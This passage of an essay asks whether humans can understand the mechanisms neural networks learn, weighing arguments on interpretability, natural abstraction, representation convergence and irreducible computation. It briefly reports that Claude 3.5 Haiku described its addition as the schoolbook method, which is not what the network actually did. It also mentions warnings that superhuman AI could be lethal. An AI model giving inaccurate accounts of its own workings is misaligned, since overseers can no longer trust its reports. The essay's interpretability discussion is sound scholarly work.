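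If a limit on human understanding is soft, the subject isn't closed to human minds, but there's no guarantee that anyone will ever understand it. Boudry and colleagues compare human thought to a universal computer, which can carry out any computation unless the task demands infinite resources. But people have limited time and money, so they can't finish many tasks that a universal computer could finish in principle. For example, if each step in an investigation requires twice as much work as the one before, the thirty-first requires about a billion times as much as the first, and nobody will ever get that far.

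### Is grasp more than a feeling?

Vlerick and Boudry treat grasp as irrelevant to whether people have access to the world. They quote the philosopher J. D. Trout, who held that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt disagrees with Trout. In *Discussion note* (2004), he argues that understanding is practical and matters to knowledge. He claims that it involves skill, and that scientists who cannot use a theory skilfully don't understand anything through it. He doesn't claim that the feeling of understanding matters.

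In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a supercomputer announces that the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42, and no one knows what this means. In an essay for The Conversation, Boudry uses the story to illustrate having a correct answer without comprehending it. Quantum mechanics doesn't belong in the same category, though Boudry says some people would put it there. Physicists can build things with quantum mechanics, extend it to new cases and notice mistakes in it, and nobody can do any of that with 42.

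De Regt's criterion explains the difference. A theory is intelligible to scientists in some context if they can recognize its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations (this version is quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. On this view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

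Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply the criterion to machines. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and argue that it would not satisfy scientists, who would want to know how it arrived at its predictions. At the time, they put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in the same category. Finding a better battery material by computer would not count as understanding either, unless chemists could use the principles behind it elsewhere without computation.

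De Regt's account changes where the examples belong in Vlerick and Boudry's table. By his criterion, quantum mechanics is intelligible to an expert who knows roughly what to expect from a quantum experiment, even though no one can picture the theory. In the 1920s, Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics, which used abstract tables of numbers, was unintelligible because nobody could visualize it. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt explains that he still thinks visualization matters, but as one tool among several. It helps many scientists use a theory, and others manage without it.

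Whether Ptolemaic astronomers understood the planets also depends on what counts as understanding. De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding does not require truth, because scientists often get it from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. On this view, a skilled Ptolemaic astronomer who could see what the theory implied for the night sky might have had some understanding of the planets. Vlerick and Boudry, by contrast, say that someone with an Earth-centred model does not understand the Sun's motion at all.

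They can reply that the astronomer was skilled but still wrong about the solar system, and that closure concerns the solar system itself. This seems right, because whether a mechanism is closed to human minds depends on whether people can find out what it really is, and skill in using a false account won't tell them that. The review of de Regt's book raises a related worry, that a just-so story invented to fit the facts could satisfy his criteria.

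Vlerick and Boudry can also reply that they never counted a useless string of symbols as access. They hold that representational understanding requires a coherent network of ideas that bears on the relevant facts, and 42 isn't one. But then some skill is part of access. They also write that the psychological state that accompanies a correct representation is irrelevant. This is plausible for a feeling or a mental picture, but much less so for an ability to work with the theory. If no human could do anything with a true statement, it would be strange to say that humans had access to what it describes.

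The dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish between feeling that a theory makes sense, having a mental picture of it, and being able to use it. The feeling is poor evidence that someone understands the theory, and the mental picture is useful but optional. People do need some ability to use the theory, though they may need computers for the exact calculations. De Regt's criterion leaves room for this because, according to the review, he offers it as a sufficient condition, so theories may be intelligible in other ways. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) also gives Vlerick and Boudry some support. It says that which theories count as intelligible can change over time, so a theory that nobody can use well today may become usable with training.

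Skill is also easier to test than a feeling. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes asking people what would happen if things were different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* measures understanding partly by how precisely someone can predict, and across how wide a range of circumstances. It adds that science requires the ability to explain, since someone might predict how an object will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words. Many people who use chatbots every day probably have a good sense of what a model will do but no theory of how it works.

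### What Newton gave up

Chomsky thinks that, after Newton, scientists eventually stopped trying to show that the world is intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. In the seventeenth century, Galileo, Descartes and many of their contemporaries expected the world to turn out to be a machine, in which things move because other things push them. People find such a machine intelligible, since a skilled craftsman could build one. But in Newton's theory of gravity, the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another with nothing in between, and he never found a mechanism. A student can understand his law of gravity without understanding how gravity could act across empty space.

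Someone can be able to use a theory without accepting its picture of nature. In the interview with Brain Inspired, de Regt says that the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens followed Newton's mathematics and had the skill to use the theory, but could not accept that nature was like that. De Regt calls this metaphysical unintelligibility, to distinguish it from being unable to work with a theory.

The nineteenth-century physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach thought such complaints were nonsense and that people simply get used to strange theories. De Regt partly agrees, because later physicists did accept action at a distance, but he says that getting used to a word isn't the same as being able to use the concept. He adds that ideas about intelligibility can inspire research as well as obstruct it. Huygens's belief in a mechanical universe led him to reject Newton's gravity, but it also helped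 him develop his own theories.

Chomsky regards the case of Newton's gravity as a sign that some things are mysteries for humans. Boudry and colleagues object that he switches between saying that people will never find the answers and saying that people can't understand them. Newton's gravity supports only the second claim, since people did find the law and used it very successfully.

Later physics also weakens the conclusion that people had reached a limit. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, gravity's effects travel through space-time at the speed of light instead of acting instantly across empty space. So the old suspicion of action at a distance was partly right, and people with the same kind of brain as Newton eventually found a better theory, although its curved space-time is even harder to picture. Chomsky could fairly say that the world still isn't intelligible in the way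 a clock is, but that complaint is about how intuitive the theory is.

### Where a neural network fits

Vlerick and Boudry do not discuss neural networks, so applying their scheme here goes beyond their claims. Physicists had a short law for gravity but no mechanism that made sense to them, whereas people can follow every step of a neural network's arithmetic but lack a short account of what it achieves. A seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted the world to be a machine would have been satisfied with the network's mechanism, but would still have lacked an explanation of how it selects the next word.

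People have both access to and a grasp of some mechanisms inside networks. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. That account is true as far as the experiments show, and anyone who knows a little geography can follow it. When the same model described how it added 36 and 59, it gave the schoolbook method, which is easy to grasp but isn't what the network did. This isn't a case of closure, because researchers found better evidence about the actual mechanism, but people who judge explanations by how much sense they make will tend to accept false ones like this one.

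People can probably know facts about the geometry of a network's activations without grasping them intuitively. In ordinary space, at most three directions can all be at right angles to each other. A layer with 10,000 neurons has activations in a space of 10,000 dimensions, where two randomly chosen directions are usually within about one degree of a right angle. The typical cosine of the angle between them is about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Such a space has room for far more than 10,000 directions that barely interfere with each other. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, a network uses this extra room to represent more properties than it has neurons. These directions are easy to calculate with even though people can't picture them, so the inability to picture them would be a poor reason to call the network closed to human minds.

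It is hard to see how anyone could confirm a case of neither access nor grasp inside a network. A researcher who cannot tell what a pattern of activations represents may have found something that no human could ever describe, or may only need a better experiment, and the two situations feel the same to the researcher. The researcher may also be in the position that Vlerick and Boudry's table omits, unable to guess what the pattern means but able to recognize the answer if another person or a machine suggested it.

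A theory that is neither closed to us nor counterintuitive can still be unsurveyable, meaning too long for anyone to hold in mind or check as a whole. Suppose a complete account of a large model consisted of a billion short statements, all as clear as "this part detects the names of cities". Someone who read one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 950 years to finish. Nothing in the account would be strange or beyond the reader's understanding, so the only difficulty would be its length, as with some computer-assisted proofs in mathematics.

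A theory that is a billion statements long shouldn't be treated as a kind of counterintuitive theory, because the remedies are different. Better metaphors and years of practice help people understand curved space-time, but they don't shorten a list of a billion statements. Dividing the work does help, and a thousand readers could get through the list in about a year. That would be enough if each part of the model worked independently. If the behaviour depended on how the parts affected each other, the readers would also have to compare statements from different parts of the list, and a billion statements form about 500 quadrillion pairs. Most of those pairs might not matter, but the readers would need a way to know which ones did.

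The example of the Higgs boson is therefore only partly reassuring. Physicists could divide that work because they already had a theory of how the pieces fitted together, and each group could rely on the others' results without repeating them. For a large neural network, people might have a true account of every piece and still lack such a theory. Length would then be a soft limit that more people and better computers could raise, but whether anyone could use the whole account would depend on whether it had a shorter, true summary.

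## The case that learned mechanisms are within human reach

Optimists see a general reason to expect that a large network can be described accurately in a shorter form, at least if it handles new inputs well. They also know of no barrier to people understanding that description. Very different networks also seem to learn some of the same things, many of which people already have words for.

### Why a network that generalises should have an explanation

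Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that trained networks generalise, meaning they give good outputs for inputs outside their training data. Suppose someone trains a network to tell even numbers from odd ones, using half of the numbers up to a million. A network that had only stored the answers would do no better than guessing on the other half, so one that gets nearly all of them right must have learned a regularity, such as that the last digit determines whether a number is even.

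They define structure as compressibility. A process has structure if people can describe it in fewer bits than they need to list the observations it produces. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, but nothing shorter can replace a table of random noise.

1. The natural world has structure, which is why people can write down laws for it.
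2. Training data are samples of the world, so they inherit some of its structure.
3. A network can generalise only to the extent that it learns or approximates this structure.
4. A network that generalises therefore contains structure, and there is an ideal description of its behaviour in terms of that structure for researchers to find.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this ideal description the network's ur-explanation. They accept that networks also memorise some answers and sometimes rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, so not every ur-explanation will be interesting.

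The argument is weakest where it moves from structure to a description that people could use. Training already compresses a far larger amount of text into a language model's billions of weights, and those weights might be close to the shortest description of what the model does. In that case the ur-explanation would exist but be nearly as long as the network. Even a much shorter description might be as useless to a human reader as a zip file.

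Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories were far from true. They argue that a network's success on new inputs would be just as miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They conclude by the same reasoning that a researcher's explanation of a network is probably close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of intervening on them.

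A false theory can still make successful predictions, as Ptolemy's astronomy did when it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well. But a false explanation is much less likely to pass a test at every layer than a test of outputs alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to rule out false explanations.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

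Even if an explanation exists, it may use concepts that people can't acquire. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the set of concepts a machine has and $C_H$ for the set its human interpreter has. If $C_M \subset C_H$, the interpreter already has every concept the explanation needs. Otherwise the machine has some concepts that the interpreter lacks, written $C_M \setminus C_H$. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation.

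An alien concept is one that matters to the model's computation and that nobody could make understandable to humans. The set of alien concepts, $C_A$, is a subset of $C_M \setminus C_H$. One alien concept would be enough to establish a narrow claim of cognitive closure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi sometimes describe alien concepts as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms, but that is a weaker condition than being unlearnable. Nobody could have translated "electron" into Aristotle's vocabulary, but people learned the concept anyway. To count as alien, a concept must be one that people could not learn even by extending their vocabulary.

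A concept that nobody can recognise would be hard to identify by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to decide whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by changing the pattern. For example, researchers made Claude 3.5 Haiku misrepresent the state in a sentence about Dallas by switching on the California features. But researchers normally need examples labelled with a property before they can check whether a pattern carries information about it, so the criteria can confirm that a network has a familiar concept but are little help in finding one that nobody can recognise.

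Explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or absent. It has two versions:

- **Strong:** everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class" is understandable to humans.
- **Weak:** most of what is important for its behaviour is understandable to humans.

Both versions allow people plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools, so they concern the scaffolded mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the explanation to be readable by people and to grow more slowly than the number of weights. For instance, if its length grew with the square root of the number of weights, a model a hundred times larger would need an explanation only ten times longer. The conjecture is that such explanations exist, but finding them could still take a lot of resources.

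Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both principles as conjectures and say they give no arguments that either is true. They argue only that interpretability research depends on the weak version, because researchers could not get far if they couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. That dependence is a good reason to care whether the weak version is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

The strong principle is also worded too vaguely to prove or refute. Nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class. If the class contained only intelligences that humans can understand, the principle would be true by definition, and if it contained every possible intelligence, there would be little reason to believe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the word "most" in the principle by the share of variation in behaviour that people can explain, but by that measure a model could count as mostly understood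 even if it did something dangerous and inexplicable one time in 1,000.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch gave a more ambitious reason for optimism in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argued that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this universality to that of computers.

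A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose table is written on its tape. A more advanced machine may be faster, but it cannot compute anything that a universal machine cannot. A person with enough paper and patience can follow such a table too, so people are universal in this sense. If explanation works the same way, an advanced AI might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not have an explanation that people were unable to understand.

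However, a person can simulate a computation without understanding it. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to process one token. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds without a break would finish in about 32,000 years, and would then know which token the model gave the highest probability, but not why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related point that the full record of a network's computation on an input is a formal proof that the network gives the resulting output, but usually a poor explanation of it.

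A defender of Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, so people could simulate, step by step, a mind that does understand the network. But carrying out those steps would not give a person the simulated mind's understanding. Turing universality shows that people can run the network's algorithm. Deutsch's argument also requires that they can always find out what the algorithm does and understand the answer.

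History gives this further claim some support. People have learned to explain electrons and curved space-time, and nobody has yet produced an explanation that people demonstrably cannot learn. But until recently, every known explanation had come from a human, so the historical record could not have included one that humans were unable to form.

The analogy is still useful because it shows how closure could apply to monkeys but not to people. General-purpose computers are universal, unlike simple calculators, so a small change in design can remove a whole class of limits. Something similar may have happened when our ancestors acquired language. However, mathematicians can define universality for computers and prove which machines have it, while nobody can yet do the same for explanation.

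### Natural abstraction

People could understand machines without being universal explainers if machines tended to learn human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the claim that all sufficiently capable networks learn the same concepts from the weaker claim that people can learn whatever concepts a network has. Evidence that networks share our concepts supports explanatory optimism, while evidence that they don't would leave open whether people could learn the unfamiliar concepts.

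The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect humans and AI models to share concepts. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a plan for testing it. The idea is that any chunk of the world contains a huge amount of information, but only a small summary of it matters far away. Jupiter contains about $10^{54}$ atoms, but an engineer predicting its pull on a distant spacecraft needs little more than its mass and position. Any mind that had to predict the spacecraft's path would benefit from tracking those few numbers.

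Wentworth thinks that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. He adds that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. His project ultimately aims to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. Researchers could then compare these abstractions with the ones that people or networks use.

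A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* called the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false". The commenter argued that different languages, cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions, even though human brains are much more alike than a brain and an AI are likely to be. This is a fair objection to the idea that every mind will form the same concepts. It is a weaker objection to explanatory optimism, since people can learn the concepts of another language or field.

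In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the natural abstraction hypothesis from Wentworth's formal account of what an abstraction is. They wrote out formal proofs of several of his theoretical results but criticised the project's progress, methods and relevance to AI safety. Theorems about idealised systems can show that useful summaries exist without showing that a trained network uses them.

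Optimists also need a stronger claim than the hypothesis. If most human concepts are natural, a capable machine will probably have most of them. That would make the machine easier to talk to, but it doesn't follow that people have most of the machine's concepts. A network trained on millions of protein sequences may learn useful summaries that no human has had a reason to notice.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

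Researchers can test for convergence directly by comparing the internal representations of different networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns from either might arrive at the same model of that world.

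Two networks rarely have matching neurons, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each network's activations. If a photograph of a bus and its caption have two neighbours in common out of ten, that pair scores 0.2. The overall score is the average

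$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in the two networks.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to overlap with those of the vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations work for many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find a good one. They also think that training favours simple solutions, which would narrow the choice further.

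They prove convergence for an idealised case. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, the similarity between the network's vectors for $a$ and $b$ settles at

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, the ratio is 4 and the logarithm is about 1.4. A network that saw images and one that read captions would arrive at the same number, provided that every event had exactly one image and one caption. Huh and colleagues also found that the co-occurrence of colours in images and in text each produced a layout of colours roughly like the one people perceive.

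Real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a caption can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech. They also report that agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

Critics then questioned the measurements themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers raise certain scores by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers, from which researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated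 the scores, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced.

The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in how far apart they represent them. They called this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

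*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the agreement about neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other vehicle. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pairs instead, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between networks of the same kind held steady as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and language networks share broad categories, but found no evidence that they converge on finer detail.

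The drop from 0.135 to 0.008 is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because the test is stricter in a larger collection, where the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the original item. When Koepke and colleagues looked at the nearest 1% instead, about 150,000 items in the largest collection, agreement remained stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, therefore attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale.

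Shi and colleagues also think Gröger and colleagues' correction may have removed a real trend because of how it treats the best match between layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the trend survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) proposed that networks share a wider web of relations even where distances differ. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in that web were between nearest neighbours. They regard convergence on the overall geometry as an open question.

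Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, under the convergence hypothesis, spurious correlations may be mistaken for genuine representation. The results fit the modest claim that capable networks represent broad categories similarly, but it is unclear how much else they share.

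That modest reading gives optimists some support, because broad categories such as vehicles and animals are human categories too. But current models learn largely from photographs and text that people made, and Huh and colleagues note that developers often set out to imitate human reasoning. The overlap might shrink in systems with different data and goals. Huh and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover special-purpose systems, such as one that predicts protein structures.

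Comparisons with human brains bear more directly on whether people share a network's concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains also approximate the Platonic representation, then models should match brain activity better when they are larger, are trained on a wider range of tasks, or handle several kinds of data. Even a close match would be limited evidence, though. People can't describe most of what their own visual system computes, so a network could resemble it closely and still be hard to explain.

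A lack of convergence also wouldn't show that a network had alien concepts. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, a vision network groups a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model groups its caption with captions about the same model of car. People can easily understand both groupings, even though they differ.

### Elements people understand, at the wrong level

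McGinn conjectures that people understand things through elements and laws. This also supports the optimists, since a network consists of simple neurons that follow known rules, though McGinn does not make this argument about networks himself.

One objection is that the useful concepts may lie at a higher level than the neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that turning low-level explanations into higher-level ones may be difficult or even impossible. They point out that scientists don't generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics. They add that a flock of birds or a marketplace may be hard to understand by studying its members one at a time, and that AI systems made of many interacting models could be similar.

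People can often study the higher level directly, which weakens this objection. Physicists had working laws of thermodynamics in the 1850s, when many scientists still doubted that atoms existed. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the answer "Austin" from a prompt about Dallas also fits McGinn's scheme at a higher level. Its elements are features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and its laws describe which features promote or suppress which others.

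Some networks may have no higher-level description that people could use, though. Programmers divide software into parts with clear jobs partly because they need to understand it. Training rewards good predictions whether or not the network divides into parts that people could understand.

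## The case that learned mechanisms are beyond human reach

People can be pessimistic about interpretability without thinking that networks are beyond human understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone, guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. But in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that they would still urge a foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability.

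They describe a demonstration in which researchers at the lab Transluce asked a small model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. The researchers found strong activations that they had earlier linked to dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a chapter. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but thought the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. His complaint is that progress is slow, and more work could remedy that.

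Other pessimists think more work won't be enough, for at least four reasons. A network may hold too much detail for any short description. There may be no quicker way to find out what it computes than to run it. It may use concepts too advanced for us. Or the inside of the network may be the wrong place to look for explanations. Only a barrier that comes from how human minds are built would amount to cognitive closure, and most of these arguments, if correct, would also apply to minds built differently from ours.

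### Too much detail for a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a paragraph is unlikely to capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, that would suggest that the model itself could be far smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. A shorter account also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system is dangerous.

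*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) explains why the description might have to be long. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has about $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ games, if a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, and nobody knows a compact way to judge who is ahead. People have long written instructional books on Go, but the books largely fail to capture how to play it well. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information.

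They think that most of the world is more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so anyone who wants to recognize and talk about balloons has to store each one separately. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object.

1. A network that performs well in a complicated world must store a great deal about that world.
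2. Much of this is peculiar detail that nobody can derive from a shorter set of rules.
3. So no short description would work as well as the network does.
4. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
5. So people cannot understand the network.

The fourth step is the weakest. Lillicrap and Kording say only that compactness has been necessary so far, and that people might find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact. An encyclopedia of easily understood facts about balloons would be too long for anyone to memorize, but nobody would call it incomprehensible.

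A network could also store a lot of facts and use a simple procedure to look them up. Researchers traced a model's steps from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and the same steps might work for hundreds of cities. A full account would then need one description of the steps and a long table of places. Lillicrap and Kording also separate short principles from long data, but they look for the principles in the training recipe. They recommend studying the layout of the network, the scoring rule and the learning procedure, which already fit into a few pages of code.

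The demand that an explanation fit in a paragraph is also too strict. Hendrycks and Hiscott want an explanation that ideally fits in a person's limited short-term memory, but molecular biology wouldn't meet that standard either. They report that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which they take as a sign that the individual parts matter less than their organization. But the result also suggests that the file of weights is larger than necessary, so its size is a poor guide to the length of the shortest good explanation.

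A system with many parts doesn't always require a long description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to specify the state of all 5,000 at any moment. The example shows little more than that this is possible, because the network's pattern of connections forced its activity to be that simple.

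*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge which objects in a scene were closer, using one image for each eye. The task required working out which points in the two images belonged to the same object. They expected the network to look for correct matches, but when they traced its weights, they found that it mainly suppressed wrong ones. That strategy can be described in a sentence, but judging depth is a narrow task, and Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with a wide range of abilities to be much harder to compress into a short description.

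Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from more than a decade of disappointing results:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision. Researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different collection of text and the pattern vanished.
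- Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The method had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

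These failures are good evidence that the methods were weak and that researchers oversold them. They are much weaker evidence that no method could work, for the same reason that applied to McGinn's appeal to philosophy's long history of failure. Researchers also discovered most of these failures by testing the explanations, so they can at least tell when an account of a network is wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly against trying to understand AI from the bottom up, and don't conclude that people cannot understand it. They want researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study storms without tracing molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens those patterns to change what the model does.

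If the size argument fully succeeded, the theory of a large network would be unsurveyable. A mind with a thousand times our memory could hold a longer description, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that only superhuman minds may ever understand such a network. But even that mind could not find a short description if none exists, and a large enough network's description would exceed its memory. Since the barrier comes from the length of the description and the finite memory of every mind, rather than from a peculiarity of human thought, it would not be cognitive closure.

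### Computations without a shortcut

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks that trained networks rely on irreducible computations, whose results nobody can find with much less work than it takes to run every step. By contrast, adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time is reducible, because the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives 500,500 straight away.

Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, built very simple learning systems to see what training produces. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row determines the next. At each position, one of two rules sets the cell's colour based on the three nearest cells in the row above. The first, rule 4, makes the cell black only if the middle one of the three is black and the other two are white. The second, rule 146, makes it black if all three are black, or if only the left or only the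 right one is.

He started with a single black cell and looked for an arrangement of the two rules that would make the pattern last exactly 50 steps. A program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept any switch that didn't make the result worse.

This task has an easy solution. Under rule 4, a lone black cell copies itself down the grid forever, so a person could use rule 4 everywhere except where the cell should die, and put rule 146 there. Wolfram notes that one well-placed use of rule 146 is enough, but that random changes normally miss this solution. His program usually found a tangled pattern that happened to die out on time, and different runs found different tangles. He saw much the same when he trained a grid to compute a simple mathematical function, which took 50,000 random changes.

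He concludes that training picks out whatever happens to work, and that most of what works is irreducible. He compares training to building a wall from stones that are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. On this view, people can trace every step of a network but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of it. They could force a network to be understandable, but he thinks it would lose most of its power.

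Looking tangled doesn't prove that a computation is irreducible. Someone who had never seen the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 might think the sum had no shortcut. Wolfram says we can "expect" the processes his systems use to be irreducible, and he bases that expectation on his wider theory of computation.

Training also gave his grids little advantage for finding orderly solutions. In the 50-step task, the program had to get only one result from one starting point, so a solution that worked by chance was as good as one based on a general principle. The optimists' argument from generalization is much stronger for language models, which have to continue sentences that were not in their training text. Still, his experiment weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's suggestion that a model with a simple explanation could probably be much simpler, because a simple solution existed and training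 did not find it.

The best reply comes from Wolfram himself, who holds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where a shorter account works. For example, people can use a gas's temperature and pressure even though nobody can follow all its molecules. He doubts that the pockets in a neural network will correspond to anything people care about. The account of the step through Texas is a small counterexample, because it is short, has been tested, and describes something the model was actually doing with information.

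Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical when neuroscientists compare brains to gases. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be different and carry the effects of years of learning. The weights in a network are roughly like brain cells in this respect. So averaging over neurons is unlikely to work as well as averaging over atoms, and researchers have to find summaries that depend on what the network has learned.

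If a computation is irreducible, as Wolfram argues some are, people can still state all its rules, run it and check the result. They lack a shorter theory because none exists, so there is no theory that human minds are closed to. The full record of the steps would be too long for a person to survey. A superhuman machine might run the steps much faster, but it would still have to run them.

### Concepts that are too advanced

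The claim closest to McGinn's is that some minds could use concepts that humans cannot form. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a version of it in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he calls an AI's decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on the words "completely" and "100%". In his example, a bank's network approves or rejects mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. Naming the two most important facts behind a rejection leaves out 98 others that contributed, while listing all hundred with their weights tells the applicant almost nothing. Yampolskiy concludes that no substantial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. By that standard nobody understands the tides, since every readable account of them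 leaves something out. People can still have a true theory of the tides, and having such a theory would be enough to rule out cognitive closure.

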